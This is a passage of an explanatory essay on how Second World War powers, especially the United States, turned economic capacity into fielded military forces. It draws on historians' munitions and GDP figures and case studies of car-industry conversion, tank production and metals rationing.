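# Industrial mobilization in the Second World War as a test of how latent power becomes fielded power

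## What is latent power, and how did each country's compare with the arms it produced?

Industrial mobilization means turning a state's economy over to making arms and supporting armed forces. Every great power in the Second World War did this, but at very different speeds. The United States spent about 1 per cent of its national income on the military in 1939 and more than 40 per cent in 1943, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison in *The economics of World War II* (1998). The Soviet Union lost much of its western industry to the German invasion of 1941 but still made more tanks and combat aircraft than Germany in 1942. Germany and Japan began the war with strong forces ready for use, but their enemies could eventually draw on much larger economies, so much depended on how fast those enemies could turn their industrial capacity into armed forces.

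### Latent and military power

In the chapter *Wealth and Power*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes latent power from military power. Latent power is the wealth, industry, technology and population from which a state can build military strength. Military power is the state's existing army and the air and naval forces that support it. A state needs latent power to become strong, but having it does not guarantee military strength. At the end of the twentieth century, Japan had a huge economy but a small military that relied on the United States for protection, so Mearsheimer did not consider it a great power.

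Mearsheimer measures power by a state's assets rather than by results. The political scientist Robert Dahl had defined it by its effects, saying that A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. Mearsheimer objects that on this definition nobody can assess the balance of power until the fight is over. It would also lead to the odd conclusion that Russia was stronger than France in 1812, because Russia destroyed Napoleon's invading army even though the French had more and better troops. The timing objection matters more for forecasting, since a planner in 1940 could count steelworks and divisions but not the results of future battles. However, assets predict results only loosely. In the spring of 1940 the German army beat British and French forces of roughly its own size and strength, which Mearsheimer attributes to strategy.

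He thinks national income measures latent power well enough between countries at similar levels of development, but it misleads when an industrial country is compared with a half-industrial one. Britain and Russia had similar gross national products (GNP) for the century before 1914, but peasants produced much of Russia's and ate a good part of what they produced, which left the state little to spend on artillery. Latent power depends on "mobilizable wealth", the part of a country's wealth that its government can put into its forces, and on industries able to make modern weapons. The difference showed in the First World War, when Germany built 47,300 aircraft between 1914 and 1917 and Russia built 3,500.

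Mearsheimer therefore uses an index for 1816 to 1960 that gives equal weight to a country's iron and steel production and its energy consumption. He switches to GNP after 1960, partly because steel lost its central place in the leading economies around 1970 and partly because the best American and Soviet GNP figures start in 1960.

The choice of measure greatly affects the comparison between Germany and the Soviet Union, the closest contest of the war. On the index, Germany held about 36 per cent of European industrial strength in 1940 and the Soviet Union about 28 per cent. On Harrison's figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the two were level in 1938. By 1942, with the Germans deep in Soviet territory, the index puts Germany ahead by more than three to one, but the GDP figures put it ahead by only about three to two. Part of the difference probably arises because the Germans overran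 more than half of Soviet steelmaking capacity, while Soviet national income fell by roughly 40 per cent. An index built on steel therefore shows a larger loss than GDP does.

Even a perfect index would measure only potential. States spend different fractions of their wealth on arms, turn the money into weapons with different efficiency, and buy different kinds of force. Between 1840 and 1860, Britain had close to 70 per cent of the industrial strength of the European great powers but no army that could threaten the continent, because a large army would have been of little use across the English Channel. The United States was also rich but had small forces in the 1930s.

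### From money to forces in the field

Fielded power means equipped, trained and supplied forces that a state can use now, where it needs them. The term suits a question about timing better than military power, which also includes forces that are not ready or are in the wrong place. A division halfway through its training in the United States, for example, belongs to the American army but cannot defend the Philippines. Conversion is the whole process by which latent power becomes fielded power, and it has five steps.

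1. A government provides money and places orders.
2. Firms build or refit plant and obtain machine tools.
3. The plants turn out weapons, ammunition, aircraft, tanks and warships, which together make up munitions.
4. The armed forces combine those munitions with people, and train them as units.
5. Ships, railways and depots carry the units to the theatre of war and keep them supplied there.

Each step takes time, and the conversion lag is the total time from the decision to convert to the arrival of usable forces. In the United States, some steps ran well ahead of others. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reports that by the middle of 1942 American agencies had issued war contracts worth more than the entire gross national product of 1941. Munitions output in 1942 was more than four times that of the year before, but the armed forces numbered about 4 million that year,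 on the way to 11.4 million in 1944. *Acquisition in World War II* (Bokel and Clark) quotes President Roosevelt's call on 3 January 1942 for munitions to use against the enemy "in every appropriate theater of war", a purpose that a tank still in a Detroit yard did not serve.

Delay of this kind can tempt a rival to act during a closing window, a period in which it is stronger relative to the other state than it expects to be later. Similar questions arise in the current competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI systems. An AI buildout means building data centers and expanding the supply of chips and electricity for AI.

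### The course of the war to 1943

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later. Between April and June 1940 German forces overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and Italy joined Germany as France was collapsing. For the next year Britain and its empire fought Germany and Italy with no other great power fighting alongside them. In March 1941 the United States, still neutral, began Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied allies with arms, food, materials and vehicles.

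Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and within six months it held almost all Soviet territory west of Moscow. Japan, at war with China since 1937, attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. The Axis powers (Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners) held the most territory in 1942. By then Japan had taken the Philippines, Malaya, Burma and the Dutch East Indies, and German armies were advancing towards the Caucasus oil fields. The German force at Stalingrad surrendered in early February 1943, and Italy left the Axis that September.

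Harrison splits these years at the end of 1941 or some way into 1942. He argues that military skill and surprise counted for more than economic weight until then, and for less afterward. He does not claim that the turn was obvious at the time, and quotes the historian Richard Overy, who doubted that any rational person in early 1942 would have guessed how the war would end.

### The economies before the war

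Harrison's 1998 overview compares the great powers' 1938 GDP in international dollars at 1990 prices, using the frontiers of the time and excluding colonies. He warns that the estimates are indicative and not precise.

| Country | Population (millions) | GDP ($ billion) | GDP per head ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 130.5 | 800 | 6,134 |
| Soviet Union | 167.0 | 359 | 2,150 |
| Germany (without Austria) | 68.6 | 351 | 5,126 |
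| United Kingdom | 47.5 | 284 | 5,983 |
| France | 42.0 | 186 | 4,424 |
| Japan | 71.9 | 169 | 2,356 |
| Italy | 43.4 | 141 | 3,244 |

The American economy was larger than the German, Italian and Japanese economies combined. It was more than twice the size of Germany's and almost five times the size of Japan's. The Soviet Union matched Germany in total output but had well over twice as many people.

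Steel output supports the American comparison with Germany. A parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Steel output* puts 1939 production at 47.1 million tons in the United States and 22.0 million in Germany, including Austria and the Saar. The ratio is 2.1 to one, the same as the GDP ratio when Austria is counted with Germany. Statista's *Output of the main industrial products in the Soviet Union* puts Soviet iron and steel output in 1940 at about the German level. Statista is an aggregator and a weak authority on its own, but its comparison fits the rough parity between Soviet and German GDP. Japan fought its war on roughly 8 million tons of steel a year.

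A foreign planner who judged American latent power by its 1938 national income would have underestimated it, because national income measures output and so leaves out idle plant and unemployed workers. Harrison points out that the United States had far more idle capacity that year than the other powers, and by 1944 its GDP had reached almost twice the 1938 level. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* reasonably argues that there was no American production "miracle", because the usual growth figures start from this depressed base.

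Colonies distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Britain's colonies (not counting dominions such as Canada and Australia) together had a GDP of about $285 billion, the same as Britain's, but it came from 454 million people, or little more than $600 a head. This is Mearsheimer's peasant problem on a larger scale. The Anglo-French side of 1938 had 1.4 times the GDP of Germany, Italy and Japan if the empires and smaller allies are included, but 0.7 times if they are not. The great-power coalitions that had formed by 1942 were much less evenly matched. For the countries that would eventually fight on each side, Harrison finds an Allied advantage of 2.4 to one in 1938, a low of 2.0 to one in 1941, after the fall of France, and 3.1 to one in 1944.

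### Munitions output, 1935 to 1944

In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, formerly head of the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, published estimates of the volume of combat munitions each major belligerent had produced, in billions of dollars at 1944 American munitions prices. Harrison reprints them in his 1988 article. The row for 1935–9 is an annual average.

| Year | United States | Canada | United Kingdom | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
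|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1942 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1943 | 38 | 1.5 | 11 | 14 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1944 | 42 | 1.5 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

Before the war, Germany produced as many arms each year as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Its output did not grow from 1940 to 1941, while almost every other country's rose. The ratios that mattered to the countries at war were those between one country's output and another's.

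| Ratio | 1935–9 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Germany | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Soviet Union to Germany | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| United Kingdom to Germany | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| United States to Japan | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 |

American munitions output was a quarter of Germany's in 1940, three quarters in 1941 and about 2.4 times as large in 1942, though the American economy had been more than twice the size of Germany's throughout. The United States already outproduced Japan in 1940, before its great expansion, and its lead tripled between 1941 and 1942. In 1941 Germany produced fewer munitions than the Soviet Union and about as many as Britain. But armies fight with weapons accumulated over years, and the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 had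 several years of heavier production behind it.

*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* claims that at its peak in late 1943 and early 1944, the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies together. Goldsmith's annual figures, which omit Italy, come fairly close to this. American output was about 85 per cent of the other five countries' combined total in 1943 and 82 per cent in 1944.

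Goldsmith valued every country's weapons on one American price list, which is a sensible way to compare volumes because it removes the effect of high Soviet weapon costs or low Soviet wages. But the totals then depend on what was cheap or expensive for American factories to make in 1944, and a Soviet or German price list would give somewhat different ratios. Rounding matters most in the early years. If Goldsmith rounded the 1940 figures to the nearest half billion, American output that year could have been anywhere between a fifth and three tenths of German output. Rounding can't explain the rise in the ratio of American to German output from below one in 1941 to well above two in 1942.

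The Soviet column is the least reliable. An official Soviet index, first published in 1965, put munitions output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level. Harrison (1989), in *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944*, noticed that this conflicted with Soviet counts of weapons, in which production of military aircraft rose fourfold over those years and production of armoured vehicles more than tenfold. He concluded that the index followed spending at current prices, and that it understated growth because the prices the Soviet government paid for munitions fell by about 30 per cent between 1941 and 1944. His own index, built mainly from the weapon counts, shows a fourfold rise.

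Goldsmith's figures imply that Soviet arms output grew by a factor of 3.2 between 1940 and 1944. If Goldsmith was right about 1944 and Harrison was right about growth, output in 1940 was closer to $4 billion than $5 billion. If Harrison was right about growth but Goldsmith was right about 1940 instead, output in 1944 was closer to $20 billion, and the Soviet Union stayed ahead of Germany to the end of the series rather than falling just behind, as it does in Goldsmith's figures.

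The Soviet historian B. V. Sokolov doubted the production counts themselves. He argued that factories must have inflated their reports, because the reported production implies Soviet equipment losses two or three times Germany's, even in periods when the Red Army was winning. Harrison was not persuaded. Military inspectors had checked quantity and quality in the defence factories since 1939, and managers openly reported missing their targets in the worst months of 1941. In December 1941 reported aircraft output was only two fifths of plan. Managers who were falsifying reports to save their lives would presumably have claimed better results. Harrison also thought the heavy losses believable, given how wastefully Soviet commanders used their tanks. His argument seems stronger, though it supports the general size of the Soviet effort better than any exact ratio to Germany's.

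### Arms compared with economic base

If latent power turned into munitions at the same rate everywhere, each country's share of munitions would equal its share of GDP. The next table compares the two shares for five powers, as percentages of the five-power total, using Harrison's GDP figures for 1938 (with Austria counted in Germany) and Goldsmith's figures for munitions output.

| Country | Share of GDP, 1938 | Share of munitions, 1940 | Share of munitions, 1942 | Share of munitions, 1944 |
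|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 9 | 38 | 46 |
| Germany | 19 | 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Soviet Union | 18 | 29 | 22 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 21 | 17 | 12 |
| Japan | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

In 1940, countries' shares of munitions production bore little relation to their shares of 1938 GDP. Germany's share of munitions was nearly double its share of GDP, while the American share was less than a quarter of its share of GDP. By 1944 the match was surprisingly close, with every country's share of munitions within about six percentage points of its share of 1938 GDP.

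Some of that fit is luck, because the economies changed between 1938 and 1944. American GDP nearly doubled, the Soviet economy shrank and partly recovered, and Germany drew on occupied Europe. Compared with shares of GDP in 1944, the American share of munitions looks a little low (46 per cent, against 52 per cent of GDP) and the Soviet share high (17 against 13).

The differences in effort show more clearly in the middle of the war. In 1942 the Soviet Union produced about 2.2 times as much munitions as Germany for each unit of that year's national income, and Britain about 1.3 times as much. The United States produced at 0.85 of the German rate and Japan at 0.8. These ratios are crude because munitions and income are measured in different kinds of dollar, so only the comparison between countries is meaningful. The Soviet lead is much too large for this mismatch to explain.

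Germany spent slightly more of its national income on the military in 1942 than the Soviet Union did, 63 or 64 per cent against 61, but a smaller share of that money went into weapons. Harrison estimates that Germany spent about 0.9 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay that year, while the Soviet ratio was 2.6 to one. In explaining Soviet arms output, Mearsheimer gives more weight to the way the Soviet Union had organized its factories for mass production.

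Japan is the only country in the table whose arms production stayed below what its economic base would suggest throughout. It devoted 33 per cent of its income to the military in 1942, about half the German proportion. The figure reached 76 per cent in 1944, when the war was going badly and collapse was close. Britain, by contrast, produced more arms than its economic weight would suggest until 1942. Its share then fell because American output had grown so fast, not because its own had fallen.

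The United States overtook Germany in munitions production in 1942, by which time its economy was nearly three times as large. Its lead reflected that size rather than exceptional effort, since it produced less munitions per unit of national income than Germany did in every year from 1940 to 1944.

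## How did the United States turn civilian industry into arms production?

Large-scale American rearmament began in May 1940, when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, and war production peaked in November 1943. In those three and a half years, the government paid for new factories, toolmakers struggled to equip them, carmakers stopped making cars, and officials fought over how much the economy could produce. Some of the delay was physical, since a tank plant takes months to build however much is spent on it, but the political delays could have been shorter.

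### Plans and early orders

The War Department had worked on mobilization plans since the early 1920s. Its planners expected the change to a war economy to take 18 months, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025). They counted from "M-Day", the first day of mobilization, which they assumed would coincide with a declaration of war, so they had no plan for rearming in peacetime. They also made no allowance for arming allies. They hoped to get 90 per cent of the Army's munitions from underused civilian factories, which they wrongly thought would be easy to adapt.

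The last of these plans, in 1939, was only 18 pages long. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, partly blames Congress, which strictly limited the number of staff officers in Washington. He also reports that the Army and Navy Munitions Board, which coordinated the two services' purchasing plans, estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper for the first two years of a war. The real requirement was nearly a million tons.

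President Roosevelt shelved the 1939 plan, which called for a single agency with power over the whole economy. Organized labour, farm spokesmen and influential supporters of his New Deal opposed such an agency. He did not want soldiers running industry, and he doubted that Congress would pass the laws the plan needed.

The planners' work still helped in smaller ways. They had surveyed tens of thousands of firms, and firms on their lists later received more than 90 per cent of the ordnance contracts that the services negotiated. From 1938 the armed forces could also place "educational orders", small contracts that taught a manufacturer how to make a weapon. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) reports Winchester's estimate that one of these orders brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year. But the Army placed only two such orders for tanks, and neither did much to prepare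 the manufacturers.

Foreign governments placed large orders before Washington did. In November 1939 Congress allowed countries at war to buy American arms if they paid cash and shipped the goods themselves. By the end of 1940 British purchases had reached $2.7 billion. American defence spending that year was $3.6 billion. Gropman thinks British and French orders helped lay the foundation for the aircraft industry's later growth. The two countries also competed with the American services for factories and materials.

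After the German attack in May 1940, Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission, a body left over from the First World War. He asked it to find the industrial capacity to equip an army of two million, build 25,000 aircraft and add 1.5 million tons of naval ships. The commission helped start a $9 billion expansion programme involving 531 manufacturers. But it had no chairman and no power to compel anyone, and the armed services kept placing their own contracts. When Roosevelt called for industry to tool up for 50,000 aircraft a year, nobody told the commission what kinds of aircraft to plan for.

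In January 1941 Roosevelt replaced the commission with the Office of Production Management, led by William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and the union leader Sidney Hillman. Defence spending rose almost fivefold that year, to $17.8 billion. The new office was more centrally directed than the commission, but at first it had no more legal authority over civilian industry. Roosevelt gave it the power to allocate materials to private firms eight months later.

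### Public money for plants and tools

Few companies wanted to build arms factories with their own money in 1940, because they did not know how long the orders would last and most of the plant would have little use in peacetime. The government first let firms write off the cost of new arms plants against tax over five years. On 22 August 1940 it set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which financed factories with public money and leased them to private companies to run. The corporation put $1.53 billion into plants for the War Department, half of it into projects for carmakers.

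The aluminium producer Alcoa shows how much this changed a company's incentives. Critics complained that it was expanding too slowly from the late 1930s to 1941. Once the Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built quickly, and its output tripled between 1941 and 1943, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

A finished factory could not produce anything without machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. In 1940 about 200 small firms, with fewer than 100 employees on average, made most of these tools. Many of the firms were afraid to expand because a sudden fall in orders could bankrupt them. Delivery took six to twelve months, and contractors lengthened the wait by ordering tools only after settling the main weapon contract. Some companies hoarded machines that other factories needed.

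The Defense Plant Corporation took over this risk too. It bought machine tools before any contractor had asked for them and kept a pool to supply urgent projects. Its first large purchase, in May 1941, came to $235 million, and its orders in 1942 reached $1.36 billion. Even so, in some places tools remained scarce for longer than buildings did. A Chrysler plant in Chicago needed more than 7,000 machine tools to make aircraft engines, and in late 1943 it had only about three quarters of them.

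### The end of car production

The car industry was the obvious source of extra capacity. It sold 3.7 million cars in 1940, employed about half a million people and had more expertise in mass production than any other industry in the world. It also used large amounts of metal that arms makers needed, including 18 per cent of the country's steel in 1939.

Carmakers had good commercial reasons to keep making cars. Annual sales had almost doubled between 1938 and 1941 after years of depression, and arms contracts looked risky by comparison. The companies argued that sudden cuts would put people out of work and disrupt defence production. Officials in Knudsen's office also feared that workers would lose their jobs before arms contracts provided new ones, and they did not yet know how much the armed forces would need.

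On 17 April 1941 Knudsen proposed cutting car production by 20 per cent for six months, starting in August. The manufacturers largely agreed, partly because he measured the cut from a year of record output, so it would hardly reduce their sales. In July a rival agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, announced a 50 per cent cut without consulting him. After the two agencies argued, Knudsen ordered a 43 per cent cut for the year from August 1941. Meanwhile, the companies tried to build as many cars as they could before the limits took effect, and steelmakers hurried to supply them.

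There was also a dispute over how much of the car industry's plant firms could adapt to make arms. Early estimates ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, and the carmakers' own were near the bottom. In October 1941 they planned to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new government plants and 38 per cent in converted car factories. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later noted that the carmakers changed their minds only after government orders had made car production impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they deliberately misled anyone, though they clearly had a motive to see obstacles.

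Pearl Harbor ended the negotiations. Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942, and an order of 24 January merged the Office of Production Management into it, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The board's chairman was Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears. At its first meeting, the board told carmakers to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas, and the last wartime car left the line on 10 February. By July an estimated 95 per cent of the industry was working on defence.

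Five months is quick, which suggests that the government could have gained time by acting in 1941, though probably less than the dates imply. Many of the contracts and machine tools that the industry used in 1942 did not yet exist in the spring of 1941. The 95 per cent figure also describes what the industry was working on, and a factory could be fully committed to tank parts for months before it delivered many. Still, an earlier stop would have saved steel, nickel and rubber, all of which were in short supply for arms makers in 1942.

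### Three routes to production

Plant conversion, the refitting of a civilian factory to make military goods, suited some products much better than others. Almost no peacetime factory could make shells or explosives, so the government had to build new plants. DuPont's powder works at Charlestown, Indiana, drew so many workers that a community of 800 people grew to 15,000. Hacker finds that the government started early enough that most of the new ammunition plants were running before the United States entered the war. Ammunition output still peaked later than any other main category, in January 1945, because American armies came late to heavy fighting in Europe and planners underestimated how long Germany and Japan would resist.

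Trucks, jeeps and small equipment came mostly from converted factories, with little delay. The Army could buy many trucks more or less straight from civilian production lines. This shows in the War Production Board's monthly output figures, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested for sudden changes in growth. Growth sped up in almost every category in January 1942, but not in vehicles, which included trucks, because vehicle production had not had to wait for new factories. Smaller firms could change products completely. International Silver switched from tableware to surgical instruments, automatic rifles and shells, and at its peak made three million gasoline bombs a month.

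Tanks, aircraft and warships needed both methods. A converted car factory could make engines, gears or other components, but few had enough space or strong enough floors to assemble a tank or a bomber. Usually, many converted factories supplied a large new assembly plant. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states worked on the car industry's defence contracts. This method used much more of the country's industry than new plants alone could have, but a delay in one component could hold up finished weapons.

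### Tanks: from 28 to 29,000 a year

In the spring of 1940, the US Army had 18 medium tanks and 10 light tanks ready for combat. It had built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, using hand tools and different designs. The infantry controlled tank development and mainly wanted light tanks to support its attacks, so the Army had no plan for mass production.

German victories changed this within weeks. In July 1940 the Army created a separate armoured force and set out to buy thousands of tanks. The Ordnance Department, which bought the Army's weapons, turned first to locomotive builders, who were used to heavy machinery. Knudsen thought they were too accustomed to making a few specialized machines at a time, and he asked K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, to apply the car industry's methods.

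They decided to build a new factory. Nobody had mass-produced tanks before, and the work needed a different layout and far more machine tools than car production. Knudsen was also still unwilling to limit car output in 1940, so taking over an existing Chrysler plant would have meant a fight he wanted to avoid. The government paid for the new factory, the Detroit Tank Arsenal, and Chrysler ran it. Construction lasted from September 1940 to April 1941.

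The Army abandoned the first tank design before Chrysler could start making it. For its replacement, the M3 medium tank, the company needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to hold parts in place during machining. The Navy and the Air Corps had higher priority for scarce tools than the Ordnance Department. Keller recalled in 1948 that the value of his early priority ratings had "melted away like snow on a hot day". Chrysler had barely begun making the M3 when the Army declared it obsolete and ordered the M4 Sherman.

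Each change was expensive because a tank had so many parts. The M2A4, an early light tank, had about 2,800 different parts and needed 2,000 blueprints, and a fault in one important part could stop the whole line. The Ordnance Department generally insisted on its changes anyway, since many came from combat experience. Carmakers coped better than most manufacturers might have because they were used to retooling for a new model every year.

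| Year | American tanks produced |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 |
| 1941 | 4,052 |
| 1942 | 24,997 |
| 1943 | 29,497 |

These are Wanek's figures. Gropman gives 3,309 tanks for 1940, almost exactly ten times as many. This looks like a misprint, because a country still building its first large tank plant could hardly have made that many in the second half of the year.

Production was far behind the official targets at first. During 1941 Roosevelt doubled the goal to 2,000 medium and 800 light tanks a month, but American factories made only about six weeks' worth of tanks at that rate in the whole year. In January 1942 he asked for 45,000 tanks during the year, and the factories made just over half that number, partly because the Army had decided it did not need 45,000 and cut the programme.

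Shortages of metal contributed to the cut. Nine tenths of a tank's components used high-grade steel, strengthened with nickel and other alloying metals, and the war had interrupted foreign supplies of those metals. The Ordnance Department rewrote the specifications for many parts to use less alloy, which did little harm to the armour or the reliability of the machinery. A shortage of steel tracks was a worse problem in November 1942. Wanek says that it delayed more than 10,000 tanks, but the true number was probably much lower, because that would be almost five months' production at the average rate for the year.

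The Detroit Tank Arsenal was in full operation by early 1942. A Michigan Tech page gives its output for December 1942 as 896 Shermans. According to the Department of War's *Detroit Tanks*, the plant made more than 22,000 tanks during the war, about a quarter of the national total. The Army had lacked tank factories in 1940, but by 1943 the country's 16 tank plants could have made about 7,700 tanks a month. They never made much more than 4,000 a month because the Army no longer wanted so many, and four of the plants closed before the end of the year.

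### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took even longer to reach its planned output. Ford intended to build one B-24 heavy bomber an hour there with car assembly-line methods, but did not reach that rate until 1944. By then, total American war production had already passed its peak. The plant eventually made more B-24s than any other carmaker's factory.

Design changes caused much of the trouble. Ford had to make 372 modifications to the initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering work and 290,000 hours of retooling. A change to the nose gun turret in 1943 took another 260,000 hours in all. Mass production saves labour by using special tools for each operation, so each design change meant altering or replacing some of the tools Ford had just built. Ford therefore began making the bombers in blocks. The factory finished a set number to the existing design while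 engineers prepared the tools for the next version, then introduced many changes together.

Such changes also made it impossible to predict what a weapon would cost. The War Department increasingly used contracts that repaid a company's approved costs and added a fixed fee. Companies could then retool without worrying about a loss, but they had less reason to avoid waste. The government later renegotiated contracts to recover excessive profits.

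### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In January 1942 Roosevelt set targets for that year of 60,000 aircraft and 8 million tons of merchant ships, in addition to tanks. Government analysts had estimated in late 1941 that the economy could sustain $40 to $45 billion of defence spending in 1942, but the new programme needed $50 to $55 billion. For 1943 the services asked for $110 billion. Harrison's comparison of war contracts with national output indicates that by the summer of 1942 the government had ordered far more than industry could soon deliver.

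Impossible goals could do harm even if they made everyone work harder, because each order gave someone a claim on steel, tools and labour. If officials approved too many projects, builders could use up steel on a factory that would never get enough raw material to run, or engine makers could get ahead of airframe makers who were short of aluminium. Total output would then be lower than under a smaller programme with its parts in balance. In July 1942 shortages of steel plate and components such as valves and turbines forced a cut in the shipbuilding programme.

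The existing priority system made this worse. Officials rated each contract by its importance, and manufacturers had to fill those with higher ratings first. But no official wanted to be blamed for delaying a weapon, so almost everything received the top rating, A-1. Contractors could also pass their ratings on to suppliers. In November 1941 the authorities divided A-1 into ten grades, and later they added new grades above it. Ratings determined which orders a steel mill had to fill first, but they did not limit total orders to the amount of steel available.

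The economist Simon Kuznets set out the problem in a March 1942 memorandum, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff think may have been the first clear statement of it. Acting on it was difficult because that spring Nelson had let the Army and Navy place contracts without his board's approval. Many officers thought the board wanted to protect a comfortable civilian economy at the expense of the war. Nelson thought officers would always put their own weapons programmes first and end up damaging the economy that had to make the weapons.

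After several rounds of revision, the board and the services cut the 1943 programme from $110 billion to about $80 billion. The size of the cut strongly suggests that the economists were right about the total, but it does not show that they were better judges of particular weapons than the services. The services still decided what to buy within the limit, and the board had no good way to tell whether the war needed another destroyer more than another bomber.

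### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, a new method of rationing steel, copper and aluminium, on 2 November 1942. Almost every weapon needed these metals. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had moved to the board from the Army and Navy Munitions Board, designed the plan.

1. Each of seven "claimant agencies", among them the War Department, the Navy and the Lend-Lease office, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed in the next quarter.
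2. The War Production Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency adjusted its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. Contractors kept what they needed for their own purchases and passed the rest to their suppliers. An allotment number went with each order and worked as a ration ticket.
5. Mills honoured the tickets and reported their deliveries to the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

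Unlike priority ratings, the tickets stood for definite quantities of metal. In the last quarter of 1943, for example, the claimant agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. It allotted them about 85 per cent of their request, which was still somewhat more than the expected supply, possibly because the board wanted to keep pressure on the mills.

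Many histories treat the plan as the turning point of American war production. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it had flooded the fronts with firepower, and the annual figures seem to support him. The War Production Board, which used a wider measure than Goldsmith's count of combat munitions, reported that output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the monthly figures do not fit this story. The plan began on trial in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, when munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime maximum. Using statistical tests, they find that total output began to grow faster in January 1942 and more slowly around the end of 1943, with no acceleration when the plan came in. Ammunition output did speed up in February 1943, but two months before the trial began.

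By mid-1943 the three metals were no longer especially scarce either. Copper production peaked in June, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and each then declined because orders fell. Agencies often left part of their allotments unused, which suggests that metal was no longer desperately short. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also dispute the reputation of Eberstadt's plan as a triumph of central planning. The previous scheme covered many more materials and decided individual manufacturers' supplies in Washington, while Eberstadt's plan left those decisions to the agencies and their contractors.

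The plan could have helped in ways that do not show up in total output, for example by stopping firms from hoarding metal. Wanek thinks it probably saved the car industry from worse disruption. In the merchant shipyards, which used a great deal of steel, output per hour of labour rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this as the most the plan could have contributed there, and attribute most of the rise to the experience workers gained by repeatedly building the same ships. Their evidence rules out a large effect on the speed of mobilization, though a modest saving of materials remains possible. Officials cut the 1943 programme separately, by revising orders, and those cuts may well have done more good than the rationing that followed.

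### Where the time went

The main steps took the following times.

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools, from order to delivery | 1940–41 | 6–12 |
| Detroit Tank Arsenal, from first construction to completion | September 1940 to April 1941 | 7 |
| Detroit Tank Arsenal, from first construction to full operation | September 1940 to early 1942 | about 17 |
| Car production, from first proposed cut to last car | April 1941 to February 1942 | 10 |
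| Car industry, from last car to 95 per cent defence work | February to July 1942 | 5 |
| Controlled Materials Plan, from announcement to compulsory use | November 1942 to July 1943 | 8 |
| War production as a whole, from the German attack in the west to peak output | May 1940 to November 1943 | 42 |

Many of these steps overlapped, so the individual lags do not add up to the total. How accurate the prewar estimate of 18 months was depends on the starting date. Eighteen months after May 1940, the United States was not yet at war and was producing munitions at a small fraction of its later rate. Output in the whole of 1941 was about 14 per cent of output in 1944. Output reached 86 per cent of its maximum in July 1943, 19 months after Pearl Harbor. If the planners were counting from a declaration of war, their estimate was close, but only because the country had already been preparing for a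 year and a half.

The rise in output at the beginning of 1942 supports the same conclusion. Pearl Harbor removed political obstacles and probably led existing factories to work harder, but no plant that the government ordered in December 1941 could have been producing in January. Much of the growth in early 1942 must therefore have come from buildings and tools ordered in 1940 and 1941. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the slow start may simply reflect the time it takes to build things, whereas older accounts blamed weak agencies and bad planning. Their explanation fits the tank programme well but the car industry less well, because nearly a year of argument there had little to do with construction.

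### Business initiative or public direction?

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. In *Freedom's Forge* (2012), Arthur Herman stresses the businessmen who worked out how to mass-produce unfamiliar products. Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), gives much more weight to public investment and government direction of industry, and argues that business leaders played down both afterwards.

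Much evidence supports Herman's view. Chrysler's engineers knew how to mass-produce a tank when the Ordnance Department did not. Ford devised its block system to solve a problem the Army had created. After Pearl Harbor, the carmakers formed a council through which they shared patents and production secrets with competitors, and large firms often solved engineering problems before passing work to smaller ones. Costs fell sharply as manufacturers learned. Gropman reports that a four-engined bomber cost about $15 a pound at the beginning of the war and less than $5 at the end. Meanwhile, Washington's early agencies often got in each other's way.

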